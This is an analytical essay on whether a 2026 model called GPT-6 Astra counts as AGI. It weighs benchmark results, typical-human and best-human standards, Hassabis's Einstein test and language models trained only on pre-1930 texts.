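OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). In the post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he also mentioned the Nvidia hardware behind Astra and 400,000 more processors to come. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

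Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, though it could still be true. More importantly, neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The Society, which has its own AGI conference and journal, added that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed.

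Some of these tests are old, such as Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a system must converse as well as a person. The Lovelace Test comes closer to measuring creativity, because the system must originate something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. For both, the AGI Society listed evidence from earlier GPT models, not from new tests of Astra. Its main evidence about Astra came from recent benchmarks, including these four.

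| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score | Standard on which it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning to act in unfamiliar environments | 62.7% or 99.9% | Typical human, judged by learning |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | Best human, in one field |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% | Economic definitions, such as OpenAI's charter |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | Expert knowledge |

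Averaging these percentages would be a mistake. Few adults could start on a research-level mathematics problem, while most can use a computer, so 60% on one benchmark may be a far greater achievement than 90% on another. Before combining results, testers have to put them on a common scale, for example by finding what share of a reference group the system outperforms on each task. The AGI Society's list has no such scale, although ARC-AGI-3 allows a direct comparison with people.

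In ARC-AGI-3, a system enters an environment without written instructions and has to explore it, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, using features that OpenAI designed.

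The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the Standard harness treats them all alike. The higher figure, 99.9%, has some merit for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and a model that loses its reasoning between moves is at a disadvantage. Anyone who cites the 99.9% should say that it describes Astra together with a particular piece of software.

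The comparison with people also comes from the run with the adapter. R&D World reported that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels it finished, with an average saving of 51.7% per level. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describing this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Human testers had shown that every environment was solvable, but no single tester had necessarily solved them all. The median is the better guide to an ordinary person, and Astra did very well by that measure.

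This result weakens one of the older reasons for denying that AI systems are AGI. When Aguilera Briones applied definitions based on learning new skills, he relied on a 2025 competition on an earlier version of the benchmark, where the best entry solved about a quarter of the problems. Astra has since done far better on a newer version. ARC Prize still said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and noted that its environments are bounded and deterministic, unlike most situations in which people have to learn. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the benchmark measures one specific part of intelligence. He thought the word "general" probably meant there would never be a single test for AGI.

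The AGI Society raised another problem with combining results, which is that they may come from different models. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. Independent mathematicians still had to examine the proof, but even if it is correct, Astra did not produce it alone. Someone who credits Astra with the best result of every OpenAI model is judging a composite, much like an imaginary person who is the best in the world at everything.

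Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, proposed ten tasks with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. This is a demanding form of the "most tasks" rule, but a system could still pass while failing any two tasks, including ones that call for outstanding creative work. In comments on Astra copied in *On Progress Toward AGI*, an online discussion, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI system had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks.

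In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accepts Astra as AGI and objects that several of Marcus's ten tasks look more like superintelligence. It accuses critics of moving the goalposts, and notes that Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* before turning to the ten tasks. The accusation has some force against anyone who raises a threshold after a system has reached it. Marcus and Brundage, however, set their threshold when they made their bet at the end of 2024, long before Astra.

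No published result for Astra covers writing a novel or making a film. Goertzel's opinion that the model lacks a creative spark is relevant, but it is one user's impression. The effect of this gap depends on how the combining rule treats an untested ability. In the invented example, if testers left long creative work off the list, they would see nine scores of 95, and the system would pass under every rule. If they counted the missing result as zero, the mean would be 85.5 and the lowest score would be zero. They could also withhold a verdict until someone ran the test, which seems the fairest course under any rule that requires every ability. If the rule requires only most tasks, they needn't wait, because nine passes out of ten are enough whatever the tenth score is.

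## The case for the typical human as the standard

The main argument for the typical-human standard starts with ordinary adults. A bus driver can hold a conversation, plan a holiday, learn a new card game and work out why a friend is upset. If anyone has general intelligence, the bus driver does, yet hardly any bus drivers could write a great novel. The argument has three premises:

1. Ordinary people have general intelligence.
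2. A correct definition of general intelligence includes every clear case of it.
3. Ordinary people cannot write great novels.

General intelligence therefore does not require the ability to write a great novel, and neither does AGI if it is simply general intelligence in a machine. This is the exclusion argument, by which a definition is flawed if it excludes people who plainly have general intelligence.

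Shane Legg says in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview, that if he set his threshold for minimal AGI much higher, it would require things that many people cannot do. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, adds that demanding definitions mislead people. Someone calls AGI a human-level milestone, defines it by what the most gifted people can do, and then reports that machines are nowhere near it. Listeners conclude that machines are far below ordinary people, when almost no ordinary person would meet the definition either. The post calls this shift from "human-level" to genius level an accidental sleight of hand and proposes separate labels to prevent it.

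| Label | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average |
| Weak AGI | Reason as well as the average person, though it may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning |
| Strong AGI | Do everything that the average person can do on a computer |
| Weak ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Equal the best people |
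| Strong ASI | Far exceed the best people |

According to the post, baby AGI already existed in 2025 and weak AGI was almost there.

### Whether ordinary people have general intelligence

Some researchers set requirements for intelligence that most people would not meet. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that real intelligence does "more with less" by applying a few deep ideas to many problems through analogy. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that people rarely think this way. In a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak, participants read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army and attacking from several directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is similar, to aim weak rays at the tumour from several directions, but in one version of the experiment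 only 3 of 15 participants found it without a hint. Most solved the problem once the experimenters told them to use the story.

Experts have similar limits. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and expert bridge players found it harder than novices did to adapt to arbitrary changes in the rules. He concludes that if we accept narrow and brittle human expertise as intelligence, we should also accept a machine made of millions of specialised modules as intelligent.

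The evidence makes it doubtful that people have a single flexible power of reasoning they can apply to anything. But ordinary people can do a very wide range of tasks, mostly by learning each one separately, so they have general intelligence if "general" means broad, as it did when the term was coined. Someone could deny this by requiring that skills transfer easily between fields, but that requirement wouldn't support the best-human standard, because a great novelist's skill may be just as narrow as a neurologist's.

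### Whether machines may face a requirement that most people fail

A definition of general intelligence should include ordinary people, such as bus drivers, just as a definition of "bird" should include sparrows. People are sometimes wrong about cases that seem clear, as when they counted whales as fish. A similar mistake is unlikely here because we formed the concept of intelligence by observing people.

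A critic can instead argue that AGI requires more than general intelligence in a machine, because we often hold machines to higher standards than people. A government that licenses mediocre drivers may reasonably require driverless cars to be much safer. But that standard is for deciding whether a car may use the road, and a car that drives only as well as a mediocre driver is still driving. Similarly, a company or regulator may need to know when AI equals the best people, but a system that falls short of that could still have general intelligence.

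We may also need more evidence of intelligence from a machine than from a person. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made this argument in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, which stores a suitable reply to every possible message, could hold a conversation without being intelligent. We know that other people don't work like this, so their behaviour is stronger evidence of intelligence than a machine's.

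Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters. Human abilities are correlated, so a person who passes a hard exam can probably do many things the exam didn't cover, and we can't assume this of a machine. This justifies giving machines more tests, but not setting a higher pass mark on each one. If someone asks for a great novel as evidence of general intelligence, other evidence could serve instead.

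Critics of this standard might instead compare an AI model with humanity as a whole. People vary, so a large population will include a few great novelists. Copies of a single model have much the same abilities, so if one can write only mediocre novels, a million of them may never write a great one. Such a model would lack something that humanity has. But the people in a village that has never produced a notable writer still have general intelligence, so the comparison doesn't show that any single copy lacks it.

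These replies therefore don't refute the exclusion argument, but the argument also counts against strict versions of the typical-human standard. Under Legg's rule a single failure disqualifies a system, but many people would fail too, because they are colour-blind, get lost easily or cannot follow a diagram. To be consistent, supporters of the typical-human standard should allow a system some gaps, as we do with people.

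### The claim that AI already has general intelligence

In February 2026 Nature published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have general intelligence. Johnson, describing the commentary for the University of California, quotes Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

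They accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but think we can recognise that people have it and a pocket calculator doesn't. They then argue that since we judge other people by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, we should judge machines in the same way and demand no more of them.

Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson:

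- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires results such as olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third, because few people could reach it. Creative work appears in the expert tier, but only at a competent level. A great novel would presumably belong in the third tier, with the breakthroughs.

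Some philosophers objected to how the commentary uses its own definition. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that it defines AGI by human abilities, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but accuses critics of bias towards humans when they reply that some of these tasks involve controlling a body. Story's criticism seems fair, but the authors could answer it by saying explicitly that physical tasks don't count.

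Will Conner suggested in the same discussion that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing new goals in unfamiliar situations. The commentary answers that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. Conner thought this answer was much too brief. On Leiter Reports, another philosophy site, a commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) said goals might matter because nobody has specified the task in a truly new situation, so a general system has to work out what is worth doing. Another commenter there replied that the models' lack of independent goals is probably a product choice, since companies want predictable models. Ordinary people set their own goals, so the typical-human standard could include this ability without requiring anything exceptional.

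Other critics reject the principle of equal treatment. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that statistically predicting the next piece of text is enough to explain what LLMs do, whereas we have nothing to replace intelligence as an explanation of human behaviour. But we can know how engineers trained a model without knowing which abilities it acquired, and Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. Besides, if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent.

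A commenter on Leiter Reports thought the comparison was too generous to machines, because LLMs have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The commenter's analogy was someone firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it to a bird's flight, and saying "see, we achieved flight". This is a good reason not to treat LLMs and people as equally efficient. It's less clear that the extra resources are relevant to whether a system has an ability, since a student who learns French with ten tutors can still speak French.

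Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus address the evidence most directly in their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay on Marcus's Substack. They argue that success on benchmarks does not establish generality, because benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions and developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on similar material. They also say that the Turing test is easy to game, since earlier chatbots fooled judges with conversational tricks, and that the commentary weakens what AGI has long been taken to mean. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also argues that existing benchmarks do not cover everything that general intelligence needs.

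Quattrociocchi and colleagues have reasonable doubts about benchmarks, although some of their evidence is dated. They called AI systems weak at handling novelty before GPT-6 Astra did so well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Their dispute is over whether current systems have the flexibility of ordinary people, so someone who accepts their criticism can still hold the typical-human standard.

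### Reliability and learning on the job

An ordinary adult's competence includes things that short tests mostly miss. In Google DeepMind's interview, Legg says that nobody expects a new employee to know everything on the first day, but the employee has to keep learning. In late 2025 he thought AI systems were not very good at this. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April 2026 Demis Hassabis similarly named continuous learning, memory and consistency among the problems researchers still had to solve.

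People also notice many of their own mistakes. Suppose a bookkeeper gets 1 entry in 100 wrong but finds and corrects nine out of ten of those errors, while a program gets only 1 entry in 200 wrong but corrects none. On a test of single entries, the program scores 99.5% and the bookkeeper 99%. But in the finished accounts, the bookkeeper leaves one error in every 1,000 entries and the program leaves five.

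There is some evidence of such a difference in judgment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold a verdict, while the models tended to give confident answers. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, gives a more everyday example. Its writer asked a model to make a change and afterwards asked whether the change had been a good idea, and the model said no. The writer compares this to a hairdresser who gives you the cut you asked for and then says it looks awful.

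Newer models may have fewer of these faults. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, tested one of Anthropic's latest models and called it "almost" AGI. He found that simple errors and invented facts no longer caused its unevenness, but it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He set a higher standard than the typical human, comparing the model with most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer.

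Chen and his co-authors answer some of these objections. They argue that people also have false memories and make confident mistakes, so errors alone do not rule out general intelligence. On slow learning, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. This argument works for a skill that someone already has, but not for a job that keeps changing, where an employee who cannot remember what happened last week will fall behind however good they were at the start.

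David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, offered a better defence. He compared LLMs to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory, and denied that such conditions mean a person lacks general intelligence. If he is right, the exclusion argument applies to memory as well as to writing novels, because a definition that required lasting memory would exclude people with severe amnesia, who clearly seem to have general intelligence.

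Supporters of the typical-human standard therefore have to decide how much it requires. If it requires only the kind of intelligence that all these people share, a system can qualify with poor memory and little ability to learn on the job. The LessWrong post calls this weak AGI. If it requires the competence of an ordinary adult, as the standard says, a system must also have adequate memory, learn on the job and be reliable. The exclusion argument doesn't support this stronger requirement, but Legg argues for it separately, on the grounds that we would hesitate to put a machine in the same category as ourselves while it kept failing at things we expect of almost anyone.

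### Superintelligence as a separate word

One practical argument for the typical-human standard is that we already have the word "superintelligence" for the higher level. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* recommends using it for systems that equal or exceed the best people. If "AGI" also meant equalling the best people, we would have two terms for nearly the same thing and none for a machine with ordinary human competence.

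*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the Nature commentary, observes that in practice people often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, and that "AGI" brings to mind film robots such as C-3PO. "Superintelligence" does not always mean the level of the best people, either. Legg reserves it for systems that go beyond what human minds can achieve, so a machine that could write a great novel but do nothing beyond human reach would not qualify.

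The argument is a good reason to give the two levels different names, but a weaker reason to call the lower one "AGI". We could instead call it "minimal AGI", as Legg does, and require people to say which level they mean.

### Early warning

The LessWrong post also argues that a high threshold hides progress that should worry us. If the first named milestone is a machine that equals the greatest scientists and artists, the public may hear "it's not AGI" every year until such a machine appears, and by then it might be too late to prepare. A lower threshold would draw attention while people still had time to act.

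The uneven abilities of AI systems strengthen this argument. A commenter on the post recalled a chart from the research group AI Impacts illustrating that the first system to reach human level at everything would already be far above it at most things. If we don't call a system AGI until its weakest ability, perhaps writing fiction, equals the best human work, its abilities in programming or persuasion might have passed that level years earlier.

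Another commenter objected that the post's baby AGI has little to do with the dangers people associate with AGI. The post's author replied that the best-known warnings, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, are about superintelligence. This reply supports calling the weaker system AGI, but it also weakens the case for raising the alarm about it. Announcing AGI too early could even make people complacent if they expected a catastrophe and saw none.

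A single label is a crude warning. Legg says in the interview that a system may be superhuman in one area and fragile in another, and that we need to know which areas are which to understand the risks. Aguilera Briones notes that research on the behaviour and risks of AI systems can go ahead without settling what AGI means. A government worried about cyberattacks, for example, should test whether a system can carry them out. The early-warning argument is most useful for public discussion, because people there hear the label but seldom see the tests.

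### Passing the threshold with little visible effect

Legg accepts that if AGI needs only ordinary competence, it might arrive without much happening. A typical person is not going to be a Mozart or an Einstein, he says, so a machine that does what people typically do "doesn't necessarily revolutionize the world". He still regards minimal AGI as a historical moment, when machines enter a similar category to us. Critics may reasonably feel that a term that has attracted so much money and fear should refer to something with larger consequences.

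Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat the lack of economic effects as evidence that AGI has not arrived. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from its labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also cite a 2025 report that only a minority of firms were seeing meaningful returns.

The weight of this evidence depends on what the typical-human standard includes. A system with average reasoning but poor memory could arrive with little economic effect, because employers would still need people to supervise it. A system with all of an ordinary adult's competence at computer work, including reliability and learning on the job, would be much harder to overlook. A company could run millions of copies of it, and if they cost less than wages, employers would have a strong reason to use them. Firms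 take time to reorganise, so a few years without a large economic effect would not prove that no such system existed. But if a system were cheap and widely available for much longer and still had little effect, that would be good evidence that it lacked something ordinary workers have.

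## The case for the best human creative work as the standard

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, names "true creativity" as a key capability that AGI would need, and his example is inventing a game as deep as Go. By this standard, a machine that could do everything an ordinary adult does at a computer, but never had a memorable idea, would not be AGI. His standard is close to what Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, calls full AGI.

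People defend the best-human standard with three main arguments that don't depend on each other. The first is based on the full range of the human mind, the second on the long-standing expectation that AGI would transform the world, and the third on what original work reveals about a mind.

### The full range of the human mind

The human mind is the only general intelligence we know of. The argument is that we learn what general intelligence is from everything human minds have done, including general relativity as well as everyday tasks. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as "the system that can exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can", according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*.

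"The human mind" can mean a design that all people share, or the mind of one person. If it means the design, it should be compared with a method of building AI, judged by what the best system built that way can do. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) leans towards this view, suggesting that a system's architecture or method of construction should have the potential for exceptional ability, as the human brain does. On this reading, one model's failure to write a great novel is only weak evidence about the method. If "the human mind" means one person's mind, defenders of the higher standard have to explain why that person should be Einstein rather than a typical human.

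In a conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis told a Stanford audience that when Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, Kasparov's brain impressed him more than the machine did. Kasparov could compete with the computer at chess and also speak five languages, take part in politics and drive a car. A bus driver has most of the abilities that Deep Blue lacked, so this appealing picture of general intelligence depends little on Kasparov's genius. That genius showed in his chess, which was the one thing the machine could do.

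Great achievements also depend on earlier work. Nobody in 1600 could have produced general relativity, because the necessary physics and geometry did not yet exist, but people in 1600 had general intelligence. Benrimoh and colleagues note that human-level intelligence has existed throughout our history, including long periods when people had far less information.

Falling within the range of human ability is different from covering all of it. Anyone who wants to know when machines will be able to do everything that people can do is right to require that they match the best human creative work. But the argument gives no reason to deny that a system has general intelligence because it can't match that work, since we don't deny that people have general intelligence when they can't match it either.

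### AGI as the technology that would transform the world

Legg accepts that a machine with ordinary abilities might arrive without much happening. But Hassabis, speaking at Stanford, predicted that AGI would arrive in about 2030 and have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast described AGI as AI that is "smarter than humans at just about everything". Supporters of the best-human standard can say that investors have paid for this kind of AI and critics have feared it, so a definition that a machine with little impact could meet describes something else.

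One reply is that the most dramatic predictions were about superintelligence, not AGI. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) distinguishes the two. It treats general intelligence as a requirement for superintelligence, then asks whether superintelligence could be impossible even if AGI were possible. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it concludes that superintelligence would almost surely be possible. If "AGI" already meant a machine that equalled Einstein in physics and the best people in everything else, much of that question would disappear.

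The reply also suggests why people expected so much of AGI. If they thought superintelligence would soon follow, they could call AGI transformative without requiring it to equal the best people. But people never used the term consistently. The book for which Ben Goertzel needed a title covered systems beyond the human level, and in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the computer scientist Hector Zenil says that some people regard AGI as a form of superintelligence and that there is no clear boundary between the two. Past usage therefore allows the best-human standard but doesn't require it.

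Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, avoids the problem by using another term. He prefers "powerful AI" because it lacks the science-fiction connotations of "AGI", according to Business Insider. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats a definition from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI has the following properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing, so that it can prove unsolved theorems and "write extremely good novels".
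- It can use every tool available to a person working at a computer, with more skill than the most capable people.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment.
- Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

Amodei describes AI that equals or exceeds the best people as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He chose this level because he thinks it is the one that raises civilizational concerns. Someone can focus mainly on this level, as he does, without claiming that less capable AI isn't general.

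AI may not have to equal the best people to transform the world, since millions of cheap copies of a competent office worker could also transform it. Specialised systems can have large effects as well, so a large effect is a poor sign of general intelligence. Hassabis reports that more than three million researchers use the database of protein structures that DeepMind made with AlphaFold, a program that can't hold a conversation.

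The argument is stronger for science than for fiction. Millions of people of average ability might never have found general relativity, however fast they worked. Hassabis wants AI to help with goals such as limitless clean energy, and he thinks this will take systems that form new hypotheses "like the best scientists do". If he is right, exceptional scientific ability would make a great practical difference. Exceptional fiction would probably make much less, since a machine that only wrote one great novel a year would leave most of the economy unchanged.

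### What original work shows

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. Hassabis calls the move a glimpse of creative thinking, but says AGI would have to invent a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go".

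Inventing a game is a different kind of problem from finding a good move in one. AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and each ended in a win or a loss, so the program could learn which strategies worked. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that games suited DeepMind's early research partly because they have clear objectives. Someone inventing a game has no win or loss to learn from, and players may need generations to discover whether the game is deep.

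Requiring an AGI to invent a game as good as Go is a severe test. Nobody knows who invented Go, and it may have no single inventor, because players altered it over the centuries. But almost anyone can invent some kind of game, and children do it in playgrounds. If the ability to invent is what matters, a playground game shows some of it, and requiring another Go adds a very high standard of quality.

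Supporters can answer that high quality is evidence of originality. A language model is trained on thousands of descriptions of games, so a passable new game might be a mixture of old ones. A game as good as Go would be harder to explain this way. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* that Hassabis reserves "true creativity" for a system that can form a new concept rather than just extrapolate from what people already know. This is a good reason to count masterpieces as evidence, but they aren't the only possible evidence, since testers could also give a system modest problems that nothing in its training resembles.

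Originality and recombination are less distinct than they seem, as some of Hassabis's own research suggests. In a 2007 study of patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, he found that the brain seems to use a shared mechanism to rebuild the past when we remember and to recombine pieces of it when we imagine something new. If human imagination works partly by recombination, a critic of AI has to say which original ideas recombination can't produce.

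Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, tries to do this. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, borrows a distinction between three kinds of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all metals expand when heated and this rod is metal, it will expand when heated.
- Induction infers a rule from many cases, as when someone heats a hundred metals, sees them all expand and concludes that metals do.
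- Abduction proposes an explanation for something puzzling, such as a theory of what heat is.

Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He thinks they can also do simple abduction, choosing an explanation from a list of known candidates as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but cannot invent an explanation for which no model exists in language. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* sets out his main example. Before general relativity, Newton's theory of gravity agreed with almost every measurement. The only known anomaly was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so Zahavy expects it would have kept Newton's theory. He thinks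 Einstein made the leap by imagining physical experiences, such as that of a physicist inside an accelerating elevator who can't tell acceleration from gravity.

The example shows that Einstein did not get his theory from a mass of data, but he did have a contradiction to guide him. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. A system that was good at deduction could notice this contradiction without any new measurements. Zahavy may be right that current models would fail to invent a way out, but the contradiction would give them a reason to look for one.

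An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gives this view some support. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. It produced a different, wrong law for each system. Zhang (2026) describes this result in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The experiment tested one specialised model, so it can't establish a limit for every AI system.

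### The Einstein test

In New Delhi, Hassabis proposed a direct test of this kind of originality. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* quotes an earlier interview in which he said his benchmark for AGI had always included inventing hypotheses as well as proving existing ones, and asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

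Benrimoh and colleagues had worked out a similar test in January 2025, with special relativity as their example. It would proceed as follows:

1. The developers fix the design of their system and its training procedure.
2. A committee names a historical discovery and supplies everything that people knew before it, with nothing from later.
3. The developers train the system on this material.
4. Historians of science help to write questions that puzzled researchers at the time, without hinting at the answer or even that an answer exists.
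5. A separate team gives the system the results of any experiment it requests, if people could have done the experiment at the time.
6. The system runs until it offers a solution or gives up, and it passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or includes it.

Benrimoh and colleagues present this standard as a test for possible superintelligence. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk made the same point against Hassabis, arguing that Einstein was an extreme exception and that a system equal to him would be far beyond general human intelligence.

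The objection is right that almost no human would pass the test. Of all the physicists at work in 1911, only Einstein produced general relativity, although the mathematician David Hilbert came close to its final equations in 1915. Even Einstein needed four years and a good deal of help with the mathematics. But Hassabis said that a system that passed would be AGI. Taken literally, this doesn't imply that a system that failed would not be, so the test excludes nobody. The objection does apply in full to his demand that AGI invent a game like Go, because he presents this as something AGI would need to do.

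Matching the best human creative work may also not be enough to qualify a system as AGI, since it might derive general relativity but be unable to plan a holiday. Some people believe this couldn't happen because exceptional creative work already requires general intelligence.

Einstein published the equivalence of acceleration and gravity in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A complete library of physics from 1911 would therefore contain the idea that Zahavy regards as the decisive leap. Finding the right geometry and the equations would still be an extraordinary feat, but much of the conceptual work would be done. A cutoff at the start of 1907 would test whether the system could make the leap on its own.

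Hindsight can help a system in less obvious ways. Someone who asks it for a new theory of gravity already knows that gravity was the right subject, while a physicist in 1911 could have spent a career on a dozen other puzzles. The library may also contain hints. In a Hacker News discussion under a comment by eqmvii, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, pointed out that people may have preserved, printed and scanned some documents because they turned out to be on the right track towards relativity.

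The judges also know the answer, and they could use it to pick out a lucky attempt. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing general relativity on each attempt, it has about a 63% chance of producing it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. The judges would recognise the successful attempt, but a scientist in 1915 would have had a thousand theories and no easy way to choose between them. To match Einstein, the system has to choose its best theory itself.

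Success on a single historical case would be weak evidence, and developers who knew the case in advance could design their system around it. In Benrimoh and colleagues' version of the test, a committee therefore reveals the discovery only after the developers have fixed their design. Benrimoh and colleagues would regard one success as remarkable and five or ten as extraordinary.

### Models that know only old texts

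Several groups have trained language models on old texts alone. The table lists four of them. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest date of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens | Before 1905 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, in different versions |
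| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | Before 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Before 1931 |

The figures come from the model card of *GPT-1905*, from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project for Polish, and from the announcement *Introducing talkie*.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running Hassabis's test. According to Zhang, citing a report in Nature, Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and tried to get it to derive quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. When he described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and it failed most of the time, mainly imitating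 the language of old physics books. Hla had even given it the elevator thought experiment, a much larger hint than Benrimoh and colleagues would allow.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data has proved difficult. Nick Levine and his colleagues found that talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly, since old documents can carry wrong dates and scanning can mix in later text. A related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, was trained separately because the standard version included some data from after 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces TypewriterLM, checks for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The models mostly do worse on events after their cutoff, as they should, but the paper warns that this can't rule out a leak. Even one page from a modern textbook might spoil the result of the Einstein test.

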